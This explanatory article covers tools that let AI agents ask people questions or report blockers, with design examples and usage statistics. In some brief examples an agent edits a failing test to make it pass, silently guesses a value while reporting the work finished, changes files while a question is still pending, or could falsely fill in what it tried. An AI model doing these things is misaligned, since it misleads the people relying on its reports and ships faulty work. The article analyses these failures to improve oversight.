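# Tools that let AI agents ask a human for help or report a blocker

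## What is an escalation action, and why give an agent one?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a company's order database, and chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Many agents also have a tool for contacting a person. The agent can use it to ask a question, request permission, or report that it is stuck and hand the task back. An escalation action is a call to such a tool.

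Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (Schluntz and Zhang, December 2024) describes agents that work independently but may return to a human for information or judgement, and that can pause when they meet a blocker. A blocker is a missing fact, a contradiction or a fault in the environment that the agent cannot properly resolve alone. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from database work. One user wants a count of "quick pit stops", but nobody has defined "quick". Another asks about countries in the Middle East, which people list differently. A third asks for statistics on schools in northern California and then names schools in the south. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fault in the environment, where an agent must fix a bug in a folder that belongs to the system administrator and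 that the agent has no right to change.

### The agent loop, with a person behind a tool call

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (or harness), lets it use tools by running its tool calls in a loop. The scaffold first sends the model the task and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that defines its inputs. The model replies with a structured request, such as the tool name `read_file` and a file path. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record of the run and sends the whole record back, and the model makes its next request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop that stops when the model replies without a tool call, which normally means that it has given its final answer. Other scaffolds wait for a special call that declares the task finished. Researchers call the full sequence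 of an agent's actions and the results it received in one run a trajectory.

Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own". It receives a tool's schema and, later, the result, but never the code behind the tool. A person can therefore answer a tool call just as a program can. The scaffold shows the model's question on somebody's screen, waits, and returns the typed answer the way it would return the contents of a file.

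LangChain, a popular library for building agents, had such a tool early on and named it "human". LangChain's *human tools* begins, "Human are AGI so they can certainly be used as a tool", where AGI means artificial general intelligence. In the source code, the working part is two lines, one that prints the model's question in the terminal and one that returns whatever the person types. LangChain describes the tool to the model as a way to get guidance from a human when it is stuck or unsure what to do next. In one documented run, a user wants to know the surname of a friend, Eric. The model does not know it and calls the human tool, and the person types "Zhu". The scaffold returns this to the model under the label "Observation", the same label used for a web-search result in the next example.

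LangChain's *Human as a tool*, an older page, shows one way that asking a person differs from calling a program: the person may answer vaguely. In its example, the agent asks for Eric Zhu's birthday and the person types "last week". The agent has to detect that this isn't a date and ask again. People may also be asleep or slow to reply.

### One task, three endings

In a hypothetical case, a retailer asks a coding agent to write a program that imports suppliers' price lists every night. The instructions include the line "if a price cannot be read, use the fallback value" but don't specify the value. The agent searches the code, configuration files and existing tests and doesn't find it. The agent could use zero, a common default in programming, but yesterday's price or the manufacturer's recommended price would also work.

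Suppose the agent picks zero. It writes the code and the tests pass. In its final message, it reports the importer as finished but doesn't mention the choice. Weeks later, a supplier sends a file with a stray currency symbol, and the shop lists forty products at a price of zero.

Suppose instead that the agent calls a tool such as `ask_human` and writes, "When a price cannot be read, should the import use zero, yesterday's price or the recommended price? I found no rule in the code or the configuration." Someone at the retailer replies "yesterday's price" a few minutes later. The agent adds that rule and finishes the job.

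Suppose instead that it is two in the morning and nobody will reply. The agent writes and saves everything except the fallback, then files a report. In it, the agent names the missing value, lists where it looked, asks the pricing team to choose, and explains that work can resume once they have. The run ends with the task reported as unfinished. The retailer loses some hours compared with getting a prompt answer, but avoids an unnoticed zero in its price list.

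### What the action is for, and what the agent does next

The message about the fallback value is a clarifying question, in which the agent asks for information that it needs and only a person can supply, then continues once it has the answer. In an approval request, the agent asks for permission to take an action. If the same agent wanted to try its importer on the shop's live database, it would know how to do so but would need somebody's permission. A blocker report, or handoff, is a structured message describing what stopped the agent, what it tried and what help it needs. The ticket in `escalate_to_human`, a tool that Chen and colleagues built for coding agents, is a good model of one. It has fields for the blocker, the evidence the agent observed, its attempts at recovery, the reason it needs outside help, the help it wants, and the point at which work can resume.

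LangChain divides these actions differently. For agents that respond to a stream of events such as incoming email, it lists "notify, question, and review". Review is close to approval. Notify covers things like flagging a document in the inbox that needs a signature, and the agent doesn't need to wait for a reply.

Escalation actions also differ in what happens to the run after the agent sends its message. A blocking request halts the agent until someone answers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, a framework for testing models. In UK AISI's *Standard Tools*, the `ask_user` tool pauses the run until the operator responds, while `notify_user` sends a status message and lets the agent continue immediately. A non-blocking request lets the agent keep working while it waits for an answer. The code editor Cursor offered this in mid-2026. According to the copy of its documentation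 at Tech Dev Notes (2026), the agent continues reading files, making edits or running commands while its question is open, and uses the answer as soon as it arrives. Other escalation actions, such as `escalate_to_human`, end the run. The scaffold then files the ticket and collects any code the agent has saved.

An agent's reason for contacting a human only partly determines whether it has to wait for a reply. An approval request must block at least the action awaiting approval, or it is pointless, though the agent could do other work in the meantime. A clarifying question can block the agent until someone answers, for a limited time, or not at all. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a design for workspaces that people and agents share, sets a time limit. In its example, a support agent's customer has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one. The agent sends a question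 with a set of options and a default that applies if nobody answers within a fixed time. The protocol has a separate message for an agent that declines to continue, for instance because the evidence is insufficient or the decision lies outside its authority. That message opens an escalation to the appropriate person or group.

### Requests the agent chooses and prompts the scaffold forces

In all the cases so far, the agent decides to turn to a person. Often, though, the scaffold starts the contact. The model proposes an ordinary action, such as deleting a file, without asking for help, and the scaffold stops it and requests a person's permission. The middleware in LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* checks each tool call against a policy that the developer sets and halts the run when the policy requires a human decision.

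Permission prompts and clarifying questions can look nearly the same on a user's screen. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents sends both to a single function in the developer's program, and execution pauses for either. Claude asks the clarifying questions through a tool called AskUserQuestion.

An agent's own decision to ask a human is easiest to confuse with a check imposed by the surrounding program when the request is for approval, because either can trigger one. In *12 Factor Agents*, Dex (2025) describes a deployment agent used at HumanLayer, a company that makes software for connecting agents with people. When the agent called the tool that puts the website's front end into production, ordinary code intercepted the call and asked a person, who refused and wrote "can you deploy the backend first?" The agent then proposed deploying the back end, but it had never decided to consult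 anyone. Elsewhere in the guide, a sample prompt tells a model to call a `request_approval` tool before sensitive deployments, which leaves the model to judge when to ask. Either the model or the surrounding program can also hand a stuck task to a human, and Dex suggests that a run of consecutive errors, three in the sample code, is a good time to do so.

Only the requests that agents choose to make are evidence of whether they recognise the limits of what they know. A forced prompt depends on the kind of action, not on whether the agent has doubts. It would do little for the retailer. Writing a zero into a file is the same kind of edit as writing the correct value, so a rule that flags dangerous commands would let it through. A person who had to approve every edit might spot the zero, if they were still reading closely.

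### Why plain text is often not enough

In a chat, an agent can ask a question in an ordinary message. The model ends its turn, the user reads the message, and the user replies, so the agent doesn't need a special tool.

It works much less well when no user is watching. A timer, an alert or another program can start an agent, and Dex has in mind agents like these that work for up to an hour and a half before they need somebody. If the scaffold treats any reply without a tool call as the end of the run, the question about the fallback value is just written to the end of a log file. No notification goes out, and the program that started the agent may well record the job as done.

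Other scaffolds keep the run going. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents the standard agent in Inspect, which runs until the model calls a tool named `submit`. If the model sends only text, the scaffold automatically tells it to continue "using your best judgement" and to call `submit` if it believes the task is complete. For the price importer, that amounts to an instruction to guess. OpenHands is a platform for coding agents, and the sample script in its *Evaluation Harness* replies to messages by telling the agent to keep working on whatever approach it thinks suitable and, in capitals, never to ask for human help. After repeated messages, the script adds that the agent may give up by running `exit`. The agent is also meant to run `exit` when it has solved the task, so the command alone doesn't show whether it succeeded or gave up.

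Developers have sensible reasons for building loops like these. A benchmark run has no human on hand, and UK AISI points out that models sometimes stop calling tools by accident, for example by announcing a tool call and then not making it. A loop that ended the run at every such slip would cut off runs that were going fine. Developers can also change the default in Inspect, or add `ask_user`. But a message with no tool call may be a question, a decision to give up, or thinking aloud, and a loop that recognises only tool calls and finished tasks gives the agent no proper way to stop before it has finished. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, text-only replies count towards an agent's limit of 80 steps, and three in a row end the run.

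A dedicated tool call removes the ambiguity and gives the scaffold something to act on. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if a developer is writing pattern-matching code to extract a decision from a model's prose, that decision should have been a tool call. Dex's proposed request format has fields for the question, its context, its urgency and the form of answer it needs (free text, yes or no, multiple choice), so an ordinary program can send an urgent yes-or-no question to someone's phone and hold the rest until morning. Dex also suggests that the model should always produce structured output, with "ask a human" and "done" as two of the available intents. Otherwise, the important choice between prose and a tool call depends on the first token (word fragment) of each reply. Dex says this approach may not improve performance and recommends trying it out.

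### Asking too little and asking too much

An agent with an escalation action can use it too little or too much. Trinh and colleagues contrast silent guessing, as with the zero, with over-asking, and remark that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. Chen and colleagues draw the same contrast for blocker reports, between over-persistence, which is continuing after the evidence shows that only outside help will work, and premature handoff, which is giving up before making a reasonable attempt to recover, for instance at a connection error that a retry would have cleared. If the fallback value had been in a configuration file that the agent never opened, its question to the retailer would have been a minor case of premature handoff.

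People notice a needless question immediately, but when an agent silently guesses instead of asking, the result looks like finished work until something breaks. User complaints are therefore likely to overstate how much agents ask.

The simplest measure of escalation is the ask rate, the share of runs in which the agent uses the escalation action at least once. It is rather crude, because a run with one useful question counts the same as a run with fifty unnecessary ones. Researchers therefore also measure question precision, the share of questions that target a real blocker, and blocker recall, the share of real blockers that the agent asks about.

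To measure success at the task itself, many studies report pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three independent attempts. This measure is generous, because under the definitions in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent with a 75% success rate per attempt has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 42% chance of succeeding all three times.

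Counting a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeds also rewards guessing. If the importer has three plausible fallback values and an agent picks one at random on each attempt, it has about a 70% chance (1 − (2/3)³) of picking the right one at least once without asking anybody. (A real model would probably repeat the same guess, which would make the inflation smaller.) To guard against this, Trinh and colleagues accept a blocker only if the agent cannot find the answer by searching or by luck, and they keep a task only if their reference models pass it at most 5% of the time without the tool for asking.

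## How are these actions built in real agents?

### How Anthropic arrived at AskUserQuestion

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could ask questions in plain text before it had a special tool for them. In Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, who works on the product, writes that answering those questions seemed to take users longer than it should. The team's first two attempts to make answering easier failed.

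The first attempt built on plan mode, in which Claude explores the code and proposes a plan before changing anything. Claude calls a tool to present the finished plan, and the engineers added a field to that tool for a list of questions. This was the easiest change to make, but it confused Claude because the plan already assumed answers to those questions. Suppose the plan for the retailer's price importer used zero as the fallback value, and Claude attached a question about which fallback to use. If the user answered "yesterday's price", the plan would be wrong, and it wasn't clear whether Claude should call the tool again.

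Next, the engineers told Claude to write its questions in a set text format, such as bullet points with the alternatives in brackets, which Claude Code could make clickable. Claude usually followed the format, but sometimes it added extra sentences, left out options or dropped the format entirely. This was too unreliable, because a program has to recognise a question before it can display it.

The third attempt was a separate tool, AskUserQuestion. Claude can call it at any point, though its prompts particularly encourage this in plan mode, where Claude can ask before it writes the plan. A call shows the questions in a dialog and pauses the agent until the user answers. The tool's schema gets Claude to supply options with its questions.

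Shihipar reports that Claude used the tool readily and that its questions worked well, but gives no figures, such as how often Claude asked questions before and after the change. The account is better evidence of why the team chose this design than of how much it helped. Claude Code has about twenty tools, and the team is reluctant to add more because each one gives the model another option to consider.

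### A question's path through the Claude Agent SDK

Developers can build their own agents on the same machinery with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK (software development kit). Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* sets out what happens when Claude asks something. Claude first produces a tool call containing its questions. For the price importer, the input might look like this:

```json
{
  "questions": [
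    {
      "question": "Which price should the import use if it cannot read one?",
      "header": "Fallback",
      "options": [
        { "label": "Zero", "description": "Store 0 and carry on" },
        { "label": "Yesterday", "description": "Keep the last valid price" },
        { "label": "Recommended", "description": "Use the manufacturer's price" }
      ],
      "multiSelect": false
    }
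  ]
}
```

One call can include up to four questions, each with two to four options. The header is a label of at most twelve characters, and `multiSelect` sets whether the user can choose more than one option. Developers can also have Claude attach a small visual mock-up to an option, which helps when the user is choosing between two page layouts.

The SDK then pauses the run and calls the developer's `canUseTool` callback with the tool's name and input. Permission prompts go to the same function, so it has to check the name. For AskUserQuestion, it shows the questions to the user. For Bash, which runs commands, it shows the command and asks the user whether to allow it.

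For a command, the function returns either "allow" or "deny". If it denies the command, it sends a message that Claude can read, for example that the user would rather compress the files than delete them. If it allows the command, it can change it first, perhaps to confine it to a test folder. Claude sees the result of the changed command, but the SDK doesn't indicate that the command was changed.

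For a question, there is nothing to permit, but the SDK uses the same reply format. The function "allows" the call and adds the answers to its input, matching the text of each question with the label the user chose:

```json
{
  "behavior": "allow",
  "updatedInput": {
    "questions": ["(the original questions, unchanged)"],
    "answers": {
      "Which price should the import use if it cannot read one?": "Yesterday"
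    }
  }
}
```

Claude receives the answers and continues. In this design, answering a question means filling in a missing part of a tool call and then approving the call.

The right answer may not be among Claude's options. For instance, the retailer might want the importer to skip the product. A developer can offer an "Other" choice that returns whatever the user types, but has to build it. By November 2026 Anthropic had also documented a `response` field for users who dismiss the questions and write a general reply, which Claude then gets instead of a list of answers. This is useful when the question is based on a mistaken assumption, for example because another team is about to replace the importer.

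A developer can also remove the question tool by accident. If the developer restricts an agent to a list of tools, such as those for reading and searching files, the agent can't ask questions unless the list includes AskUserQuestion. Some permission settings, including `dontAsk`, also prevent the SDK from calling the developer's function. An ask rate of zero may therefore reflect an agent's configuration more than its judgement.

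*Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)* (Tzolov, 2026) presents a version of the format for Java programs that works with models other than Claude, including those from OpenAI and Google. In its demonstration, a user asks which EU country to visit next, and the agent asks about interests, season and budget before recommending Portugal, Greece or Slovenia.

### When coding agents can ask

In Claude Code, a question stays open until the user answers it, unless the user has turned on a timeout that lets Claude continue without an answer. The main restriction is on subagents, which are separate agents that the main agent starts for parts of a task. As of November 2026, subagents launched through the Agent tool could not use AskUserQuestion to ask the user questions, but they can still trigger permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a subagent running in the background sends these prompts to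 the user's main session, with a note of which subagent is asking.

A subagent can therefore get permission to run a command but can't find out which fallback price the retailer wants. The main agent sees only the subagent's final result. If the subagent mentions the missing value there, the main agent can ask the user. If the subagent guesses without saying so, the main agent has little evidence that a value was missing.

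Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a tool called `request_user_input` that OpenAI restricted by mode. A February 2026 change to Codex, preserved in a modified copy of the program called *Agent IDE*, documented the tool as available only in Plan mode. It also changed the instructions for Default mode, in which Codex does the work, to state explicitly that the tool was unavailable. A later change allowed questions in Default mode but instructed Codex to make assumptions first and ask only when a question was unavoidable. This became an optional feature, which was still off by default and marked as under development in about June 2026, according to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Let a Codex skill raise a modal*.

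In the post's example, a user tells Codex to get the tests passing. One test expects an order total of $42, but the code now produces $46.20. Either the code is broken or the test is out of date, and nothing in the files shows which. Codex edits the test, everything passes, and the bug ships. Codex could have asked in chat, but according to the post, users scroll past such questions or answer them with a vague half-sentence. Asking during planning wouldn't have helped much either, since an agent may only discover a conflict like this when it runs the tests.

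OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the documentation for connecting Codex to other programs, describes a request that stays pending until the user answers, the current turn ends, or the user interrupts the turn. Codex uses separate request types for permission to run commands and to change files. But it can also use the question tool's request to get approval before a connected app does something with side effects, offering options such as "Accept", "Decline" and "Cancel". A researcher who counted every such request in a log as a clarifying question would overestimate how often Codex chose to ask.

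Cursor took a more permissive approach. It first offered its question tool in Plan and Debug modes, then extended it to every conversation, as Cursor's *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents* records. Developers can also build custom subagents that use the tool, simply by telling them to. In August 2026 Cursor still documented asking as non-blocking. (Cursor has since renamed the product Grok Build.)

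Some users reported that Cursor marked a question as "Skipped" if they took too long to answer. According to a reply about the fix in the forum thread *Problem with cursor skipping the questions*, the question now blocks again after a lost connection, so the agent won't move on without an answer. This seems inconsistent with the documentation, unless the agent is meant to continue only with work that doesn't depend on the answer. In *Agent bypassed a question screen and began modifying files*, another user reported leaving a question open for about ten minutes and returning to find that the agent had changed files. It had apparently followed the option it recommended while the question was still on the screen.

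The tool may also be missing for some models. In July 2026, a user reported in *Grok 4.5 cannot use AskQuestion tool* that the model responded that it had no such tool, although Cursor's documentation listed it as supported. The tool worked when the user switched to another model in the same chat. These individual reports don't show how common the faults are, but they are a reason to check that a tool is reachable before blaming a model for not using it.

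Two of Google's coding agents have tools for asking the user questions. Gemini CLI, which runs in a terminal, has `ask_user`, which supports multiple-choice, free-text and yes-or-no questions. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes an extension called Conductor that uses `ask_user` to confirm important decisions at each milestone. Antigravity, Google's code editor for working with agents, has `ask_question`. Its settings for reviewing plans also let a user require a review every time, never require one, or let the agent decide whether to ask for one.

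*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents on tasks with missing information. OpenCode had no native question tool, so the researchers added one. Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity had their own tools but used them little by default. The paper partly attributes this to scaffolds that strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent moves from planning to implementation. Developers have some reason to concentrate questions in planning, when the user is probably still at the keyboard and changing direction wastes little work. But that policy works only for blockers the agent can foresee.

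### Workflow and customer-service agents

A coding agent usually has a user nearby who understands the task. A workflow agent, which carries out a business process across several systems, may start without anyone watching, and the person who can answer its questions may work in another department.

An agent can be blocked because a tool requires information that the user hasn't given. TrueFoundry's *Ask User Questions*, the documentation for a commercial agent platform, gives the example of a user who asks for a new environment called "testing-1". The tool that creates environments has a required field for whether the environment is for production, and the user hasn't said. The agent could infer from the name that it isn't, but a wrong guess could apply the wrong settings. The platform pauses the agent, shows the user a multiple-choice question and resumes the run with the answer.

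LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents as a graph of connected steps, gives developers a more general way to pause a run. Code in any step can call a function named `interrupt` and pass it information to show a person, such as a question or a draft email. LangGraph saves the state of the run and returns control to the surrounding program. When the person replies, the program resumes the run, and `interrupt` returns the reply.

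A developer can put the interrupt in a step that every refund must pass through, which forces an approval, or inside a tool such as `ask_manager`, which the model can choose to call. The pause works the same way in both cases, but only the second is an escalation action.

Requests can also come from the programs that provide an agent's tools. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, these programs are called MCP servers. A feature called elicitation lets a server request information from the user while it is handling a tool call. The server sends a message and a schema describing the answer it needs, and the user can provide the information, decline or dismiss the request. Tzolov compares elicitation with AskUserQuestion, which works inside the agent and doesn't require an MCP server.

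Suppose the retailer's agent calls a supplier's server to download a price list, and the server finds two lists for different regions. The server can ask the user which one to send. The model only requested a price list and may not have detected the ambiguity. Elicitation is useful when a tool's developer knows in advance what information might be missing. It doesn't help with a problem that only the agent can detect, such as conflicting instructions from the user.

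Customer-service agents often have a tool for transferring the customer to a human colleague. Tau-bench, a benchmark that Yao, Shinn and colleagues published in 2024, includes one in its simulated shop and airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer, can look up and change database records, and must follow a written policy. Its `transfer_to_human_agents` tool takes a summary of the customer's problem. Under the policy, the agent may use it only when the request is beyond what the agent can do. A transfer ends the conversation.

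An agent can misuse this tool by transferring a customer whose order it could have changed itself, or by refusing to transfer one it can't help. Tau-bench's main score depends largely on whether the database ends up in the correct state, so it doesn't measure either error directly. If the agent should have exchanged a pair of shoes but transfers the customer instead, the order stays unchanged and the agent fails, as it would if it chose the wrong size. If the correct response was to refuse a refund, the database shouldn't change at all, so an unnecessary transfer may pass. To measure misuse, a researcher has to label which tasks require a transfer and compare those labels with the agent's calls.

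The transfer tool also distinguishes the customer from the colleague, which AskUserQuestion doesn't have to do. A customer can say which order to cancel but can't authorise an exception to the refund policy. An agent with only one way to "ask a human" might ask the customer to approve the exception, even though the customer has an obvious interest in the answer.

### Typed messages in the Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol

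Each of these products has its own format for questions and handoffs. A company that uses several of them may be unable to tell from its records whether an agent refused to decide or crashed. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, which Shahid, Suttie and Black of Brightbeam AI published as a draft in June 2026, proposes a common set of messages. It requires that an agent's deliberate abstention be distinguishable from silence, a timeout, a failure or a low-confidence answer.

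Every CHAP message lists its sender, recipient, workspace, time and type of action. A service called the Coordinator checks whether the sender is allowed to take that action, passes the message on and adds it to a permanent log. Optional extensions, called profiles, define groups of messages. The review profile has separate messages for requesting a review, approving, rejecting, overriding, abstaining and escalating. The "whisper" profile is for narrow questions with a deadline, and another profile is for handing over active work, for example between shifts.

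CHAP illustrates the difference with a refund. A support agent drafts a reply and proposes a credit to the customer's account. The credit exceeds a limit in the company's policy, so the agent requests a review. The reviewer rewrites part of the reply, changes the amount and records the reason as goodwill. The new amount exceeds a second limit, so the case also goes to another reviewer. Once they approve it, a different agent issues the credit.

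Most systems would keep only the final text after the reviewer's edit. CHAP records the edit as an override, with the exact changes and the reason for them. An optional field shows whether the reviewer kept the agent's decision and expressed it better, or replaced it with another decision. Over many cases, a company could use this field to see which reviews changed the outcome and which only improved the wording.

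CHAP's minimum set of seven methods covers things like joining a workspace and creating or completing a task, but doesn't distinguish abstaining from escalating. A company gets dedicated messages for these by adding the review profile. CHAP also lets an agent attach a confidence score, but the company has to find out what a given score means. Two models that both report 0.8 may be right at very different rates, so a rule such as "escalate anything below 0.7" would need separate testing for each model. A standard message makes an abstention easy to recognise once it is sent, but the agent still has to notice that it should abstain.

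### Choices in the design of the request

The developer of an escalation action has to decide whether people answer in free text or choose from options. Choosing an option is quick, and a program can act on the choice reliably. Options also show the user what the agent has considered, which can reveal a misunderstanding. If all three of the importer's options involve storing some price, the retailer can see that the agent hasn't thought of skipping the product. Free text suits questions whose answers the agent can't list, such as why two departments calculate the same figure differently. Claude Code offers a few options plus a space to type, which seems a sensible default. The options may still steer people, especially if the agent marks one as recommended and the user is in a hurry.

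Designers also choose how many questions an agent can ask per request. Codex's tool originally accepted up to three, with advice to prefer one unless several independent decisions were holding up the work. Asking several questions together means fewer interruptions, and it works well for the travel example because a person's budget doesn't depend on the season they prefer. But if the first answer could change the second question, there is little point in asking both at once. The agent should find out whether the retailer wants an error report from the importer before asking how to format it, for example. Batching also affects measurement, because the same four questions count as one call when asked together and four when asked separately.

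Developers must also choose which fields to require. Tau-bench's transfer tool takes only a summary, while the ticket that Chen and colleagues designed for coding agents has separate fields for evidence and attempted fixes. In Codex, a reason is optional when the agent requests permission to run a command. Required fields help the person who receives the request, and may lead the agent to check something it would otherwise have skipped. But the contents may be false, since a language model can fill in "what I tried" even if it tried nothing. The scaffold could check some of these claims against the trajectory, for example by confirming that the agent opened the configuration file it says it searched.

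Finally, the run can continue after the request or end with it. The agent should normally continue after asking about the fallback price, because the answer is short and the agent can use it immediately. Ending the run makes more sense when someone else has to take the next step, such as when a customer needs a decision that the agent has no authority to make, or when an administrator has to repair a server. Some tasks need both kinds of action. If the retailer answers the price question but the shop's database then goes offline, asking the retailer another question won't restore it, so the agent needs a way to save its work and report the fault.

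## How often do agents ask?

Researchers measure how often agents ask in two main ways. The ask rate is the share of whole runs that include a question. Studies of real users more often report the share of turns that include one, where a turn starts with a user's message and lasts until the agent stops working. A session can have many turns, so the per-turn figure is usually lower. If an agent asked in 3% of turns, and turns were independent, about a quarter of ten-turn sessions would include a question.

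### Why Claude Code stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Across 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted Claude more often as tasks got harder, but interruptions rose more slowly than Claude's questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the study.

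To find out why Claude stopped, Anthropic used a sample of 500,000 completed turns. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so they had Claude examine each pause in context and group similar reasons together. They then merged some closely related groups by hand. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
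| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

The retailer's missing fallback price would fit the 13% group. It could equally fall into the 35% group, because Claude might present the gap as a choice between possible values. To gather diagnostic information, Claude may need the user to do something it can't, such as open a page on a phone and describe what appears.

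When an agent asks a human to choose between approaches, it may also be asking to stop working. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) analyses the logs of a project in which a person and coding agents sped up low-level GPU programs. Claude Code asked 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to stop or accept the current state. A script in the scaffold sent it back to work 59 times. The evidence comes from a single project with an unusually persistent supervisor, but it suggests that agents don't always ask questions because they lack information.

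Claude asks more often on complex tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. That seems plausible, but complex tasks also involve more decisions, so an agent that asked about a fixed share of its decisions, chosen at random, would also ask more often on them. Anthropic acknowledges that plan mode may affect the result, and that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or not stop at the right moments.

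The pattern may not hold for other companies' agents either. In traffic from customers who build on Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. These figures cover any kind of involvement, not just questions, and they are upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Having Claude sort the data can also introduce errors. In a later post about giving outside researchers access to its analysis tool, Anthropic (2026) explains that a poorly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. Its own teams revise their questions over several weeks to reduce the problem. Three outside groups used the tool on conversations from April and May 2026, but the findings Anthropic summarises don't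 include an ask rate.

### A lower figure from public repositories

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, with about 229,000 user prompts and two million tool calls, from developers who chose to log their work with coding agents in public repositories. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and this share barely changed with how much of the code it wrote. Users interrupted it more often than it asked, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Anthropic had found that Claude asked more often than users interrupted.

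Baumann and colleagues were surprised by how low their figure was. Some of the gap may come from what each team counted. Anthropic had Claude look at pauses more generally, while Baumann and colleagues give a call to AskUserQuestion as their example of a clarification stop. If they counted only those calls, they missed questions that Claude asked in ordinary text. The totals are roughly consistent with their having counted only those calls, since the dataset has 8,601 of them (0.4% of all tool calls), or about one for every 27 prompts.

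The users differ too. The developers in SWE-chat were early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes it. The dataset also excludes sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent produced, and some of those may have failed because the agent guessed when it should have asked.

In the dataset, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted them to write or restructure code, compared with 2.7% when the user wanted an explanation or tests. Writing code usually involves more choices that belong to the user, which may explain the difference. The overall rate stayed fairly steady from January to September 2026, so newer models don't seem to have changed it much.

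Users often correct the agent after it has finished. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back in about 46% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. A question might have prevented some of these corrections, particularly when the user supplied missing context, but wouldn't have helped when the agent understood the request and wrote faulty code.

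### What users do without being asked

In Anthropic's February data, new users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Experienced users also let Claude run with full automatic approval more often, in over 40% of sessions among people with 750 sessions, compared with about 20% among people with fewer than 50.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves every command rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. An experienced user lets Claude work and steps in when something looks wrong. But Claude Code required approval by default, so some of the rise may come from people learning to change the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input.

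Users most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Some of them were presumably giving Claude information that it should have asked for. The category also includes corrections of ordinary mistakes, so it doesn't measure how often Claude failed to ask. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

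The approval figures are already out of date. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions in June started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. From 14 August, new sessions on several Anthropic plans started by default in auto mode, where a classifier checks Claude's actions and blocks risky ones. OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, and reports that sessions in its Auto-review mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions in manual mode.

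These changes mostly remove prompts that the scaffold forces, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent chooses to ask. When routine permission prompts disappear, people hear from the agent less, and the questions it chooses to ask make up more of what they do hear.

Users may also give those questions more thought. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. The rejections show that users don't approve every plan by reflex. But attention doesn't explain the whole difference, because a plan gives the user more to disagree with than a single command does.

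### Codex tasks are getting longer, but nobody has published an ask rate

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's internal data to study how people used Codex up to June 2026. It reports how much work people delegated, how long agents ran and how many ran at once, but not how often Codex asked a question.

Their results show why that number would be useful. The share of individual users who sent Codex at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026, according to a model's estimates. If Codex, like Claude Code, asks more often on complex tasks, its questions should have become more common. But OpenAI kept the question tool off by default outside Plan mode for at least part of this period, which would have made questions less common.

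Some people also run several agents that might need their help. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of Codex users inside OpenAI had five or more agents running at the same time at some point. About two thirds of outside users never had more than one. A question every few hours from one agent is easy to deal with, but someone supervising five agents would get five times as many questions.

The logs probably contain some evidence of agents waiting for users. When Johnston and colleagues calculated running time, they removed gaps of more than 30 minutes, which often occurred because an agent was paused or waiting for the user. Separating the pauses from the waits would help measure how often Codex needs a person, but it would miss every question answered within 30 minutes.

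### Removing information on purpose

Usage data can't show whether agents ask too rarely, because nobody knows how often they hit a blocker. An agent that asks in 3% of turns could be catching most blockers if 4% of turns contain one, but if 30% do, it is missing at least nine out of ten.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *LHAW* by creating the blockers themselves. The team, at the data company Scale AI, started with tasks from three benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, SWE-Bench Pro tests whether agents can fix real software issues, and MCP-Atlas whether they can choose and use tools from many servers. The team kept tasks that agents did reasonably well on with full instructions, so that a later failure would more likely be due to the missing information.

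A language model then divided each task's instructions into pieces that could be removed. A piece might describe the goal, a constraint, an input such as a file location, or the context needed to understand the request. The model scored each piece as 0, 0.5 or 1 for how critical it was and how easily an agent could guess it. The two scores gave a priority for removal:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

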